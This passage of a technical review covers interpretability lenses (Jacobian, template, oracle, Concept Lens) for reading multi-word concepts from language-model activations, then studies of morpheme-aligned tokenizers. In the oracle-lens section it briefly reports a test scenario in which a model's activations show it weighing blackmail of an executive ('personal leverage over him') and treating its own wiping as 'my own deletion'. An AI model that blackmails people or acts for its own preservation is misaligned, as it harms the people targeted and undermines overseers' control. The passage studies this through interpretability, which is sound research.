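The missing rows may also explain some failed experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept's lens vector for another's, the model's answer usually changed to match. In most of the failures, the original concept's vector had hardly been active, as one would expect if the model's own concept matched no single token.

### Template Lens

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a hidden state affects the logit of a token. The effect on a phrase is harder to measure, because the probability of "hole" depends on whether the model has already written "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore used another method, which they call the template lens, to build vectors for longer words.

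They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. Every passage ends just before the word would naturally appear, and never uses the word itself. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the residual stream at the last position. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the word's template is

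$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages share, and the inverse covariance plays down directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from other contexts. To read a hidden state, one takes its dot product with each template. The unembedding matrix plays no part in this, so it doesn't matter how the tokenizer splits the word.

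A theorem called Stein's lemma connects the template to the Jacobian lens. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model says $w$ when the activation is $x$. If $x$ is Gaussian, then

$$\operatorname{avg}\left(\nabla g(x)\right) = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{avg}\left(g(x)(x-\mu)\right)$$

The left side is the average effect of a small change in the activation, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures. The right side is the template, apart from its length and the constant $\lambda$. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the equation only gives a reason to expect the lens and the template to behave alike.

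On 126 multi-step questions, the Jacobian lens found single-token intermediate concepts well but did much worse as the concepts got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It also allowed swaps that didn't work with the Jacobian lens. For example, the model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changes the answer to "German", but swapping the Jacobian lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, does not.

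Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate concept. A few words rank high on many unrelated texts, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them. The vocabulary is still fixed, although its entries are chosen by people rather than by BPE. Adding each new word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

### Oracle Lens

The oracle lens removes the fixed list by training two more models. The reconstructor learns from the templates to turn any phrase into a vector. The oracle receives an activation and proposes several phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when the phrases' vectors, combined using no negative weights, come close to the original activation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in the rescaled activations.

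In a test scenario where the model can blackmail an executive, the Jacobian lens shows "black", while the oracle lens produces phrases such as "personal leverage over him". On buggy code, the oracle lens produces "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake. Gurnee and colleagues set the phrase length in tokens, four in these examples, so where a phrase ends still depends on the tokenizer. One phrase from the blackmail scenario breaks off at "expose his affair and".

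At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the text that follows, but at full stops, line breaks and similar places they can read like comments on the situation. For example, when an email announces that an AI system will be wiped, one phrase is "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The model's sampled continuations at these positions contain nothing similar, so ordinary next-token prediction doesn't explain such phrases.

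### Why fragment vectors don't add up

Adding or averaging the vectors of "black" and "hole" would take much less computation. This would have worked in the invented vocabulary 2, where the scores of a word's fragments add up to the score of the whole word. That was possible because "de" only ever followed "␣wi", so its row could contain exactly what the row for "␣wi" lacked. In a larger vocabulary, "de" might also complete "made" and "code", and one row can't contain the missing part of every word. A model can handle this because its hidden state changes after it writes the first fragment, but a lens reads only the hidden state from before the model writes either fragment.

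Addition also ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector, as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Their method, Concept Lens, instead runs the model on the whole phrase and takes the vector from what it computes next.

### Concept Lens, step by step

In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and Llama 3.1 8B should answer "event horizon." At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

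1. **Propose.** The method takes tokens from the top 100 of the lens and treats each as the possible start of a concept. It shows the model the original prompt, adds that the reader "will think a concept", and starts the answer with one of these tokens. The model completes "black" to "black hole" and perhaps to other phrases of up to four tokens. At most 25 candidates remain per layer.
2. **Derive a vector.** A second prompt, the carrier, asks the model to remember the candidate and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences between the hidden states there must come from the candidate.
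3. **Score.** The method compares each candidate's vector with the original hidden state, and ranks the candidates in one list with all the ordinary tokens.

For the second step, let $h_t(C)$ be the hidden state at position $t$ of the sentence about Paris when the candidate is $C$, and let $\mu_t$ be its average over 300 ordinary words. The candidate's vector is

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t(C) - \mu_t)$$

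The weights $\alpha_t$ are larger at positions where the same procedure, applied to the 300 words, best matches their Jacobian lens vectors. Each of these words is a single token, so it has a lens vector to compare with.

For the third step, let $q = \text{norm}(J_\ell h)$ be the hidden state after the Jacobian has carried it to the final layer. Leaving out a constant that all scores share, a candidate $C$ and a token $w$ with unembedding row $u_w$ score

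$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C)}{\lVert\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C)\rVert}\cdot q, \qquad \text{score}(w) = \frac{u_w}{\lVert u_w\rVert}\cdot q$$

Only directions matter here, because the length of $v_C$ has no clear meaning. If the carrier vector comes from another layer, the method first looks for a vector at layer $\ell$ that has nearly the same effect on the final layer.

Gong and colleagues tested the second step on another 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into air|port, derived a vector from the fragments, and checked which of the 500 original lens vectors was closest. The closest vector was the word's own for 98.0 to 99.8% of words, depending on the model. The first fragment's vector alone matched the right word for 29.0 to 58.2%, and the average of the two fragments' vectors did so for 23.4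 to 66.8%. In Gemma 3 12B, the average did worse than the first fragment alone.

The derived vectors identify the word but are not very close to its lens vector. In a related check on three models, using a variant of the lens, the median cosine similarity was only 0.34 to 0.45. The test also covers only common words with their own token, so it is weak evidence about phrases like "black hole", which have no original vector.

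### How often it finds the concept

The main test uses 2,400 prompts like the black hole example. Each describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties. Every concept is two to four tokens long in every model. About 37% are single words such as "blackmail", and the rest are phrases. A method succeeds if it ranks the concept in its top ten in at least one of the middle layers, which gives it 26 to 52 chances per prompt.

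Gong and colleagues ran Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens and with R-lens, a variant that changes how derivatives pass back through the model to improve readings in early layers. The average success rate was 36.6% with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with R-lens, compared with 21.7% for a Template Lens with 38,400 entries. In the last two columns, the researchers added the right concept to each method's candidates.

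| Model | Concept Lens, Jacobian | Concept Lens, R-lens | Template Lens | Concept Lens, Jacobian, concept supplied | Template Lens, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
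| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 80.8% |

Most failures happen because the right concept is never a candidate. Template Lens's list contains only 25.7% of the concepts, so it can't score higher than that, and it finds most of the concepts on its list. Concept Lens is also limited by its candidates, but they included the right concept more often, for 43.5% of prompts on average with the Jacobian lens.

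Once the concept is available, the two methods perform almost equally well on the two largest models. Even this comparison favours Concept Lens, because the concept has to outrank the vocabulary and at most 25 other candidates, rather than the vocabulary and 38,400 stored concepts as in Template Lens.

The results also depend on how the prompt ends. Gong and colleagues rephrased the task in a subset of the prompts and added an instruction to give only the answer. Concept Lens then found at most 4.2% of the concepts in Qwen3 14B, but 43 to 56% in Gemma. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not form the intermediate concept reliably under such prompts.

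Once a Jacobian lens exists, setting up Concept Lens on Qwen3.6 27B takes at most 0.1 GPU-hours for 52 layers. Template Lens takes 20 to 30 GPU-hours and at least $1,500 of generated text, and Oracle Lens takes an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours for a single layer. The only direct comparison with Oracle Lens is uninformative because the one layer with a public version comes just before the layers where concepts become easy to read in this model. At that layer, the concept appeared in Oracle Lens's output for 2.2% of prompts, while Concept Lens found it for 1.1% with the Jacobian lens and 2.8% with R-lens.

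### Does the concept come from the hidden state or from the prompt?

The model that proposes candidates receives the whole prompt. If the prompt describes a black hole, a capable model could suggest "black hole" even if the hidden state did not contain that concept. The same worry applies to the paper's most striking example. Llama 3.1 8B gives the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but Concept Lens returns "contradiction between the statements" only for the second. The proposer also received the contradictory puzzle, so it could have detected the contradiction from the text alone.

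Gong and colleagues also let the model propose concepts from the prompt alone, to find out how much the lens contributes. The table shows how often the candidates included the right concept.

| Model | Prompt alone | With Jacobian lens tokens | With R-lens tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 49.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.7% | 40.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.3% | 41.6% | 65.6% |
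| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.7% | 30.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

The objection is therefore largely right about the proposals. The prompt alone supplies about half of the concepts, and in four of the five models it supplies more than the Jacobian lens tokens do. Forcing the model to begin with a lens token rules out the right concept whenever that concept's first token isn't among those tried.

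In the scoring step, by contrast, the prompt enters only through the hidden state, and the ranking does depend on it. Gong and colleagues took pairs of prompts about different concepts, pooled their candidates, and kept all the vectors fixed. The right concept reached the top ten in 60.5 to 87.0% of cases, depending on the model, when they used the hidden state from the matching prompt, but in only 0.7 to 10.1% when they used the one from the other prompt.

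The method does not make very fine distinctions, however. In the same test, it ranked the right concept above the other prompt's concept in 92.7 to 99.2% of cases, but first among all the pooled candidates in only 5.1 to 13.3%. Many of the candidates ranked above it were probably near misses proposed for the same prompt. The test covers only the 98 to 204 pairs, out of 1,200, for which the method had proposed both concepts by itself.

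Another control compares the score with a ranking based only on the probability that the model would write each candidate as text, without any hidden-state reading. Concept Lens with R-lens was clearly better on Llama 3.1 8B, where it placed 98.3% of the available concepts in the top ten, against 70.6% for text probability. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 90.0% and 88.1%. This small difference is weak evidence that Concept Lens is better on the larger model, because it could use its best layer for each prompt, while text probability gave only one ranking per prompt.

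The score uses more than the first token. Gong and colleagues found 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". Concept Lens chose correctly for both prompts in 19 to 26 of the pairs, compared with about nine expected from guessing. On the three smaller models, averaging the fragments' vectors got 7 to 18 pairs right.

### Swapping one concept for another

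To test whether the model uses these vectors, Gong and colleagues removed one concept's direction from the hidden states and added another's. Each pair of prompts was about the same property of two different concepts, so a successful swap should produce the other prompt's answer. They counted a swap as clean if that answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out.

Clean swaps occurred in 15.7 to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with 0.8 to 1.6% for random directions. Adding the new concept without removing the old one worked less well, and removing the old one alone almost never produced the new answer. With Template Lens, the rate was only 1.4 to 9.8%, which is surprising given how well its swaps worked for Gurnee and colleagues. The two teams used different models, and Gong and colleagues built their own templates.

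A successful swap doesn't prove that the model reasons through the intermediate concept. A vector for "France" may promote "Paris" directly, because the two are closely related. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens paper ran into this problem with factual questions in Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer's vector worked better than swapping the intermediate concept's. One could check by adding the same concept vector to prompts about different properties and seeing whether the answers differ accordingly.

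These methods all read hidden states, whereas a top-token list describes a feature. The scoring step needs only a vector, so it could also take a feature's decoder direction $d_i$. Proposing candidates is harder because a feature has no prompt. Candidates could come from passages that activate the feature, but they would reflect what the feature responds to and might not include the phrases it promotes.

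### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

Concept Lens depends on the lens it is built on, and an independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would write next. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on five times as much text made little difference.

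This agrees with the appendix of Gurnee and colleagues, who report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token in their own models. They regard this as "a feature rather than a defect" because they designed the lens to show concepts the model is using but not about to write. It did better than the logit lens on prompts with a known concept of this kind. The GPT-2 experiment included no such prompts.

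The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is harder to dismiss because its definition averages over effects on later text. GPT-2 may be a poor test of whether the Jacobian lens is an improvement, because the logit lens already works unusually well on it and such a small model may form few intermediate concepts.

The replication in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is closer to the original experiments. The reviewer and two collaborators tested Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typos, but not for poetry and arithmetic. The reviewer thinks errors in their setup or the weaker model could explain the failures.

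### Descriptions in free text

Some methods avoid the single-token problem by having a model generate a description of a hidden state. The description can be as long as necessary, so the model can write "black hole" in full. Patchscopes, which Kaplan and colleagues used to make Llama 2 repeat split words, is one such method, and SelfIE works similarly.

The disadvantage is that a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything. Gong and colleagues cite research on Patchscopes in which familiar word associations overrode what the inserted state contained. Such errors are harder to notice than a bad token list, where a fragment like "phot" at the top at least looks incomplete.

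*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces natural language autoencoders, which add a check on descriptions of activations. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activation.

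A description can pass this check and still be false. Suppose the first model always wrote "a letter from a lawyer" when the activation represented a threat. The second model could learn to rebuild the threat from those words, and the score would be good even if no lawyer was involved. Gurnee and colleagues raise this risk. They expect the oracle lens's descriptions to contain fewer invented details because its reconstructor is trained beforehand and then kept fixed, but the oracle lens also rebuilds much less of the activation.

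Gurnee and colleagues regard free-text methods as a complement to the Jacobian lens. These methods can express longer concepts and how they relate, which a list of single tokens can't, but they take much more compute and are more likely to describe something the activation doesn't contain.

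## Tokenizers that follow morpheme boundaries

The methods for reading longer concepts keep the vocabulary and change the lens. Another approach could be to change the tokenizer so that it splits words at morpheme boundaries. A feature's top tokens would then include "broad" instead of "oad", and perhaps a suffix instead of a stray letter. Researchers have built morphology-aware tokenizers for many languages, but they have mostly tested whether these tokenizers improve model performance. Those results are only indirect evidence of whether a feature's top tokens become easier to read.

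### Scoring a tokenizer's cuts

MorphScore is a common measure of morphological alignment, or how well a tokenizer's cuts match morpheme boundaries. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) explains it with the word "books", which has one morpheme boundary, between the stem "book" and the plural suffix "-s". Recall is the share of morpheme boundaries at which the tokenizer cuts. Precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary.

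| Tokens | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| book + s | 1 | 1 |
| boo + k + s | 1 | 1/2 |
| b + o + o + k + s | 1 | 1/4 |
| boo + ks | 0 | 0 |
| books | excluded | excluded |

A tokenizer that split every word into letters would have perfect recall, so the current version also reports precision. A stricter variant counts the tokens that match whole morphemes instead of counting boundaries. In boo|k|s, only "s" is a morpheme, so precision is 1/3 (one of three tokens) and recall is 1/2 (one of two morphemes). This variant is more relevant to top-token lists because readers see the tokens themselves.

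By default, MorphScore leaves out words that are single tokens, since they don't show where the tokenizer would cut. Arnett and colleagues point out the drawback that a tokenizer gets no credit for keeping words whole. Whole words are the easiest entries to read in a list, so a vocabulary could have a low MorphScore and still produce readable lists for common words.

The correct boundaries come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts that gives each word's dictionary form. The longest string a word shares with its dictionary form counts as the stem, and whatever comes before or after it counts as a prefix or suffix. This rule splits "launched" into launch|ed and would split "widest" into wide|st, because the stem "wide" includes the disputed e. BPE's split from the four-word corpus, wi|d|est, would then have zero precision and zero recall, even though it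 isolates "-est". Its split of "lower", low|e|r, would have full recall and a precision of 1/2.

The procedure doesn't work for some languages. In Arabic, *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer") share the root k-t-b, with different vowels in between, so no cut can isolate the root. A tokenizer that only cuts text into consecutive pieces can't separate morphemes that are interleaved like this. Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai have too few affixes to test. Arnett and colleagues therefore couldn't include these three languages or any Semitic language.

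### Seventy languages

Arnett and colleagues scored the tokenizers of BLOOM, XGLM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Average recall ranged from 0.33 for BLOOM to 0.56 for Llama 2, and average precision from 0.11 for BLOOM to 0.23 for XGLM. Most of the cuts these tokenizers make are therefore not at boundaries that MorphScore recognizes.

They then compared the scores with published results on seven tasks, such as topic classification and picking the sentence with correct subject–verb agreement from a pair. The analysis accounted for each model's size and each language's share of the training data. Alignment measured by recall explained 2.4% of the variance in performance, and alignment measured by precision explained 0.5%. By both measures, better-aligned languages tended to do slightly worse.

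The negative sign may come from the measure. A tokenizer trained on little text in a language cuts its words into small pieces, which raises recall, and the model probably also does badly in that language. Llama 2 has the highest recall of the five but a precision of only 0.13, and Arnett and colleagues attribute its recall to cutting too finely. The analysis corrects for training data but relies partly on estimates, because most developers don't publish the figures. It also compares models that differ in much more than their tokenizers. Arnett and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as conclusive.

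### Changing the tokenizer within one language

In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) kept the model and its training fixed and varied the tokenizer. They trained 72 small BERT-style models, which fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, in Telugu, Hindi and English. Each model had 8.5 million parameters, excluding embeddings.

The comparison included BPE and Unigram, the other widely used algorithm. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order. Unigram gives every token a probability and chooses the split of a word whose tokens have the highest product of probabilities. Vemula and colleagues trained both on ordinary text and on text that a program had already cut into morphemes. They used two such programs, Morfessor, which finds recurring word parts statistically, and a morphological analyser for Telugu, which uses grammatical rules. The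 table gives the average score over all Telugu tasks for three vocabulary sizes.

| Tokenizer | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 50,277 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| BPE after the analyser | 67.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Unigram | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Unigram after Morfessor | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Unigram after the analyser | 73.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

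Segmenting the text with Morfessor first raised BPE's score by about two points. It helped Unigram slightly with the smallest vocabulary and hurt it with the larger ones. The choice of algorithm mattered far more, with plain Unigram scoring 7 to 12 points higher than plain BPE. Vemula and colleagues have no explanation for this gap. Plain BPE beat splitting the text into single characters by less than half a point, which is surprising and makes it doubtful that Unigram's lead would be as large in bigger models.

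Alignment in Telugu was measured against a set of correctly segmented words built for the purpose. For example, *ādhārapaḍatāmu* ("we depend") is segmented as ādhārapaḍa|tā|mu. Unigram splits it into ādhārapaḍa|tāmu, finding one of the two boundaries and adding no wrong ones, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. BPE splits it into ādhāra|paḍa|tāmu, and its precision is only 1/2 because the reference segmentation treats the stem as one unit, although *ādhāra* ("support") has a meaning of its own.

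Across the 18 Telugu tokenizers, the rank correlation between recall and average performance was 0.49 (p = 0.04). For F1, which is high only if both recall and precision are, the ordinary correlation with average performance was 0.33 and not significant. Once the analysis included the choice of algorithm, alignment still predicted performance only on tasks about sentence structure, such as identifying parts of speech. This is some evidence that splitting words at morpheme boundaries helps a model with grammar, but it rests on 18 data points and several statistical tests.

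*Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) used WordPiece, a relative of BPE that chooses merges by how much they improve the likelihood of the text. The study trained a BERT-style model for each combination of seven vocabulary sizes, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, and three amounts of tokenizer training text (5, 20 and 80 GB).

Tokenizers with small vocabularies split Turkish words almost into single letters. Those with 20,000 to 32,000 tokens often separate a stem from its suffixes, so that *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") becomes ev|lerimiz|den. Those with larger vocabularies store many inflected words whole and sometimes fuse morphemes oddly. For example, one splits *evleriniz* ("your houses") into evlerini|z, although its morphemes are ev|ler|iniz.

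Altinok concludes that better alignment goes with better results, especially for grammar, and recommends a vocabulary of 32,000 to 52,000 tokens. The published scores only partly support the link between alignment and results. The next table averages the scores over the three amounts of text, for the four vocabulary sizes at which Altinok reports an average F1 for morpheme boundaries. The parsing score is the share of words for which the model finds the right grammatical link to another word.

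| Vocabulary | Boundary F1 | Sentiment accuracy | Parsing | Grammatical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 81.9% | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 82.9% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 32,000 | 0.68 | 84.6% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 52,000 | 0.61 | 85.3% | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The vocabulary with 32,000 tokens is the best aligned, but sentiment and parsing scores are highest at 52,000, where alignment is worst. One poor run causes the dip in parsing at 32,000, and without it parsing there would only match the score at 52,000. Only the scores for grammatical features, such as case and tense, follow alignment, and the differences are tiny. Altinok writes that sentiment peaks at 20,000 to 32,000 tokens, but the scores for all three amounts of text peak at 52,000 or 128,000.

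The alignment figures leave out several tokenizers, including those with vocabularies of 20,000 and 128,000 tokens trained on the two larger corpora, because these split the test words almost into letters, at about 18 tokens per word. But elsewhere Altinok reports 1.15 to 2.3 tokens per word for the same settings. Even with perfect measurements, this design couldn't isolate the effect of morphemes, because vocabulary size also changes sequence length and the amount of training each token receives.

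A smaller experiment in the same study used actual morphemes as tokens, with a simpler kind of network. When finding names in text, the network reached an F1 of about 0.75 with morphemes, 0.70 with characters and 0.50 with whole words. This shows that morphemes are a workable unit for Turkish, but not that they work better than the fragments of an ordinary tokenizer, which the comparison didn't include.

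The two studies agree with each other more than with the 70-language result, at least on grammar. This could be because a researcher working within one language can change the token boundaries without changing the text, whereas across languages the boundaries vary along with grammar, script and the quality of the training data.

### The same vocabulary, cut differently

An even closer comparison keeps the vocabulary the same and changes only how words are split. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the German example "Rathaus" ("city hall"), whose morphemes are Rat|haus. A BPE tokenizer trained mostly on English merges t and h early, so it can never produce Rat|haus, even if the vocabulary contains both parts. LangMAP solves this by choosing splits as Unigram does, with separate token probabilities for each language.

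With the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 0.5B, this raised MorphScore recall for Turkish by 0.21 and precision by 0.07. Meister and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on five languages and Llama 3.2 1B on four, once with the original splits and once with the new ones. They tested whether each model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Only one of the nine differences in accuracy was significant, an increase from 95.3% to 96.4% for Qwen in Hungarian, and it did not recur in Llama. Languages with larger gains in alignment did not have larger gains in accuracy.

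Adding 16,000 tokens for the target language had a clearer effect, raising Qwen's accuracy from 87.3% to 91.3% in Finnish and from 83.9% to 86.0% in Turkish. Missing tokens seem to have been a bigger obstacle than badly placed token boundaries. Qwen's vocabulary has only 67 Devanagari tokens, for example, so LangMAP splits Hindi into characters, and its recall of 1.0 is meaningless.

LangMAP keeps the vocabulary the same, so a feature's top-token list can contain only the tokens it could contain before. Fine-tuning might teach the model to use "Rat" and "haus" more often, and their rows might become more meaningful, but a stem without its own token would still be missing from every list.

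*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained language models that differed only in how their tokenizers were built, and compared the results with many tokenizer properties, including MorphScore. Its main findings concern properties other than MorphScore. How evenly tokens are spread over the vocabulary, and how predictable each token is from the previous one, had the strongest rank correlations, up to 0.80, with how well a model predicts text. How the tokenizer handles digits and line breaks was related to accuracy on tasks.

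### Boundaries between suffixes

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) argue in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* that the original MorphScore overlooks the boundaries that may matter most. Arnett and Benjamin Bergen used this version to study why models do worse in some languages than in others. It covered 22 languages and measured only recall at the boundary between a stem and what follows it.

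That is a serious limitation for agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which build words from chains of suffixes, most of which carry a single grammatical meaning. The Turkish word *arabaları* ("the cars", as an object) consists of araba|lar|ı, with "-lar" for the plural and "-ı" for the case. The splits araba|ları and arabalar|ı each mark one of the two boundaries, but the original measure gives the first a perfect score and the second a zero.

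Poelman and colleagues tested how much this matters by measuring recall separately for the two kinds of boundary. They used words with at least three morphemes from 13 languages, and Unigram tokenizers each trained on a single language.

| Language | Recall between stem and suffix | Recall between suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| German | 89% | 18% |
| English | 86% | 45% |
| Hungarian | 71% | 44% |
| Finnish | 37% | 20% |
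| Turkish | 33% | 28% |
| Spanish | 38% | 48% |

In ten of the 13 languages, the tokenizer missed boundaries between suffixes more often than boundaries after the stem, but the gap varied too much to estimate one rate from the other. Poelman and colleagues argue that missing a boundary between suffixes may also do more damage. A two-letter suffix that loses a letter to its neighbour loses half its length, and the error can also misplace the next cut. They base this argument on the structure of words with several suffixes and don't test the effect on a model.

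Their other objection is to comparing group averages. Arnett and Bergen compared 11 agglutinative languages with 11 fusional ones, such as Spanish, where one ending typically combines several meanings. On average, tokenizers were better aligned in the agglutinative group, so Arnett and Bergen ruled out misalignment as the reason models do worse on agglutinative languages. But English, which is in the fusional group, had the second-highest score of all, and five fusional languages scored above Turkish, which is agglutinative. When Poelman and colleagues measured all boundaries, neither group was consistently ahead. F1 was 56% for Hungarian and 25% for Finnish in the agglutinative group, and 43% for Swedish and 16% for Portuguese in the fusional group.

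The 70-language study avoids part of this criticism, since it reports precision and doesn't average over two groups. But its answer key allows at most a prefix, a stem and a suffix, so it treats "-ları" as one unit and would count the correct cut lar|ı as a mistake. This lowers precision most in the languages with the longest suffix chains, and may be one reason precision explains so little. The Telugu and Turkish studies used answer keys that separate the suffixes in a chain, so their weak positive results are better evidence about morphemes.

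Poelman and colleagues propose counting how many different tokens can stand next to a given token within a word. The average was 2.1 in English and 7.1 in Finnish, and they suggest that text is harder to predict when more neighbors are possible. The same count could help with reading top-token lists. A reader can nearly identify the word from a fragment that can follow only two or three others, but learns little about what the feature promotes from one that can follow hundreds.

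### Correct cuts and readable lists

None of these results shows whether morpheme-aligned tokens would make better descriptions of features. Models can often rebuild a badly cut word from its fragments. If they do this well, better cuts will barely raise benchmark scores, but the fragments will still appear in the lists of tokens that features promote. Morpheme-aligned tokens could therefore make the lists much easier to read even if scores don't change, and higher scores wouldn't prove that the lists had improved.

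A byte-level model can be robust even if its features' top-token lists are hard to read. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with different tokenizers for *TokSuite*, including one that reads and writes single bytes and has a vocabulary of 259. This model was among the most robust to typing errors and other changes to the text. But a top-token list for one of its features would consist almost entirely of single letters and parts of characters. The feature for large extent would have to promote "w", "b" and "v" instead of "wide", "broad" and "vast".

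Cutting words at morpheme boundaries should help most with stems. "Broad" is a single morpheme, so a tokenizer that never cuts inside a morpheme would keep it whole if the vocabulary has room. Ordinary tokenizers already do this for common stems. Altinok found that WordPiece kept over 95% of common Turkish stems whole at vocabulary sizes from 5,000 to 52,000, but only 24 to 58% of the stems on a longer list. Morpheme boundaries would therefore help mainly with rare words.

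Splitting off a prefix correctly can make a feature's list of top tokens worse. Suppose a feature for sadness gives "␣unhappy" a score of 6 and "␣unable" a score of −2, and the two words are equally likely before the feature acts. A tokenizer that splits them into un|happy and un|able has perfect recall and precision. By the same arithmetic as for "wide" and "wife", "␣un" scores 2 and "happy" scores 4. The top token for the sadness feature is then "happy", and only the missing space before it suggests that it continues a word.

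*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) illustrates a different problem, which involves suffixes. The method subtracts the hidden states of two similar prompts and applies the unembedding to the difference, so whatever the prompts share cancels out. In a test on Microsoft's Phi-2, one prompt was about reading a novel and the other about watching a lecture, and both ended by describing it as "dull". The top tokens included "literary" and "readers" for the novel and "lectures" and "students" for the lecture. When one prompt ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", endings such as "ers", "ed" and "ly" dominated the top tokens until the last few layers.

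Several of these tokens are already morphemes. They rank high because the model has to predict whether the current word continues, and "dull" and "boring" take different endings. A morpheme-based vocabulary would probably contain the same suffixes, and a reader might still mistake them for the subject of the passage. Splitting words at morpheme boundaries would also leave capitalization and spacing variants as separate tokens, and phrases such as "black hole" would still span more than one token.

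### The missing experiment

Testing the tokenizer's role would require models that differ only in their tokenizers. The 14 TokSuite models come close. Each has about a billion parameters, excluding embeddings. They share an architecture, a multilingual training dataset that includes Turkish, and the same starting values, including the vectors of any tokens their vocabularies have in common. They also use separate matrices for input and output, which avoids the ambiguity of GPT-2's tied embeddings.

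These 14 models aren't quite enough to answer the question, because none has a morpheme-based tokenizer and they trained on different amounts of text. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 GB of text for the byte-level model and 471 GB for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The experiment would need at least two new models, one with a morpheme-based tokenizer and one with BPE, with equal vocabulary sizes and the same training text. A further control would split words into as many pieces as the morpheme-based tokenizer does, but not at morpheme boundaries. Otherwise an effect of shorter tokens could be mistaken for an effect of morphemes.

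The next step would be to train SAEs on all the models with the same recipe, at the same depth and on the same text. Feature numbers would not correspond across SAEs, so researchers would have to pair features that fire on the same words. They could then amplify each feature and measure how the probability of whole words changes, over all their tokens, which would describe the feature's effect in a way that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Readers or a judge model would then try to predict this effect from the top-token list alone.

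If badly placed token boundaries make the lists hard to read, predictions should improve with the morpheme-based tokenizer, especially for features that promote words whose stems BPE splits. Predictions should change little for features that promote words with a single token in both vocabularies. If the lists are equally hard to read in all the models, something else must be the cause, such as the later layers that the direct effect leaves out.

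The experiment would need several training runs per tokenizer, and it would have to score how informative the token lists are instead of how similar. Tuomi repeated one contrast in five networks that differed only in their random starting values. All five made the distinction, but their top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.08. Two models with different tokenizers would therefore probably have very different lists even if the tokenizer had no effect on readability.

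No published study appears to have made this comparison, and none seems to have trained SAEs on a byte-level language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs. Its abstract lists sparsity, geometry, data coverage and inference as influences on which features an SAE can recover, but doesn't mention the tokenizer.

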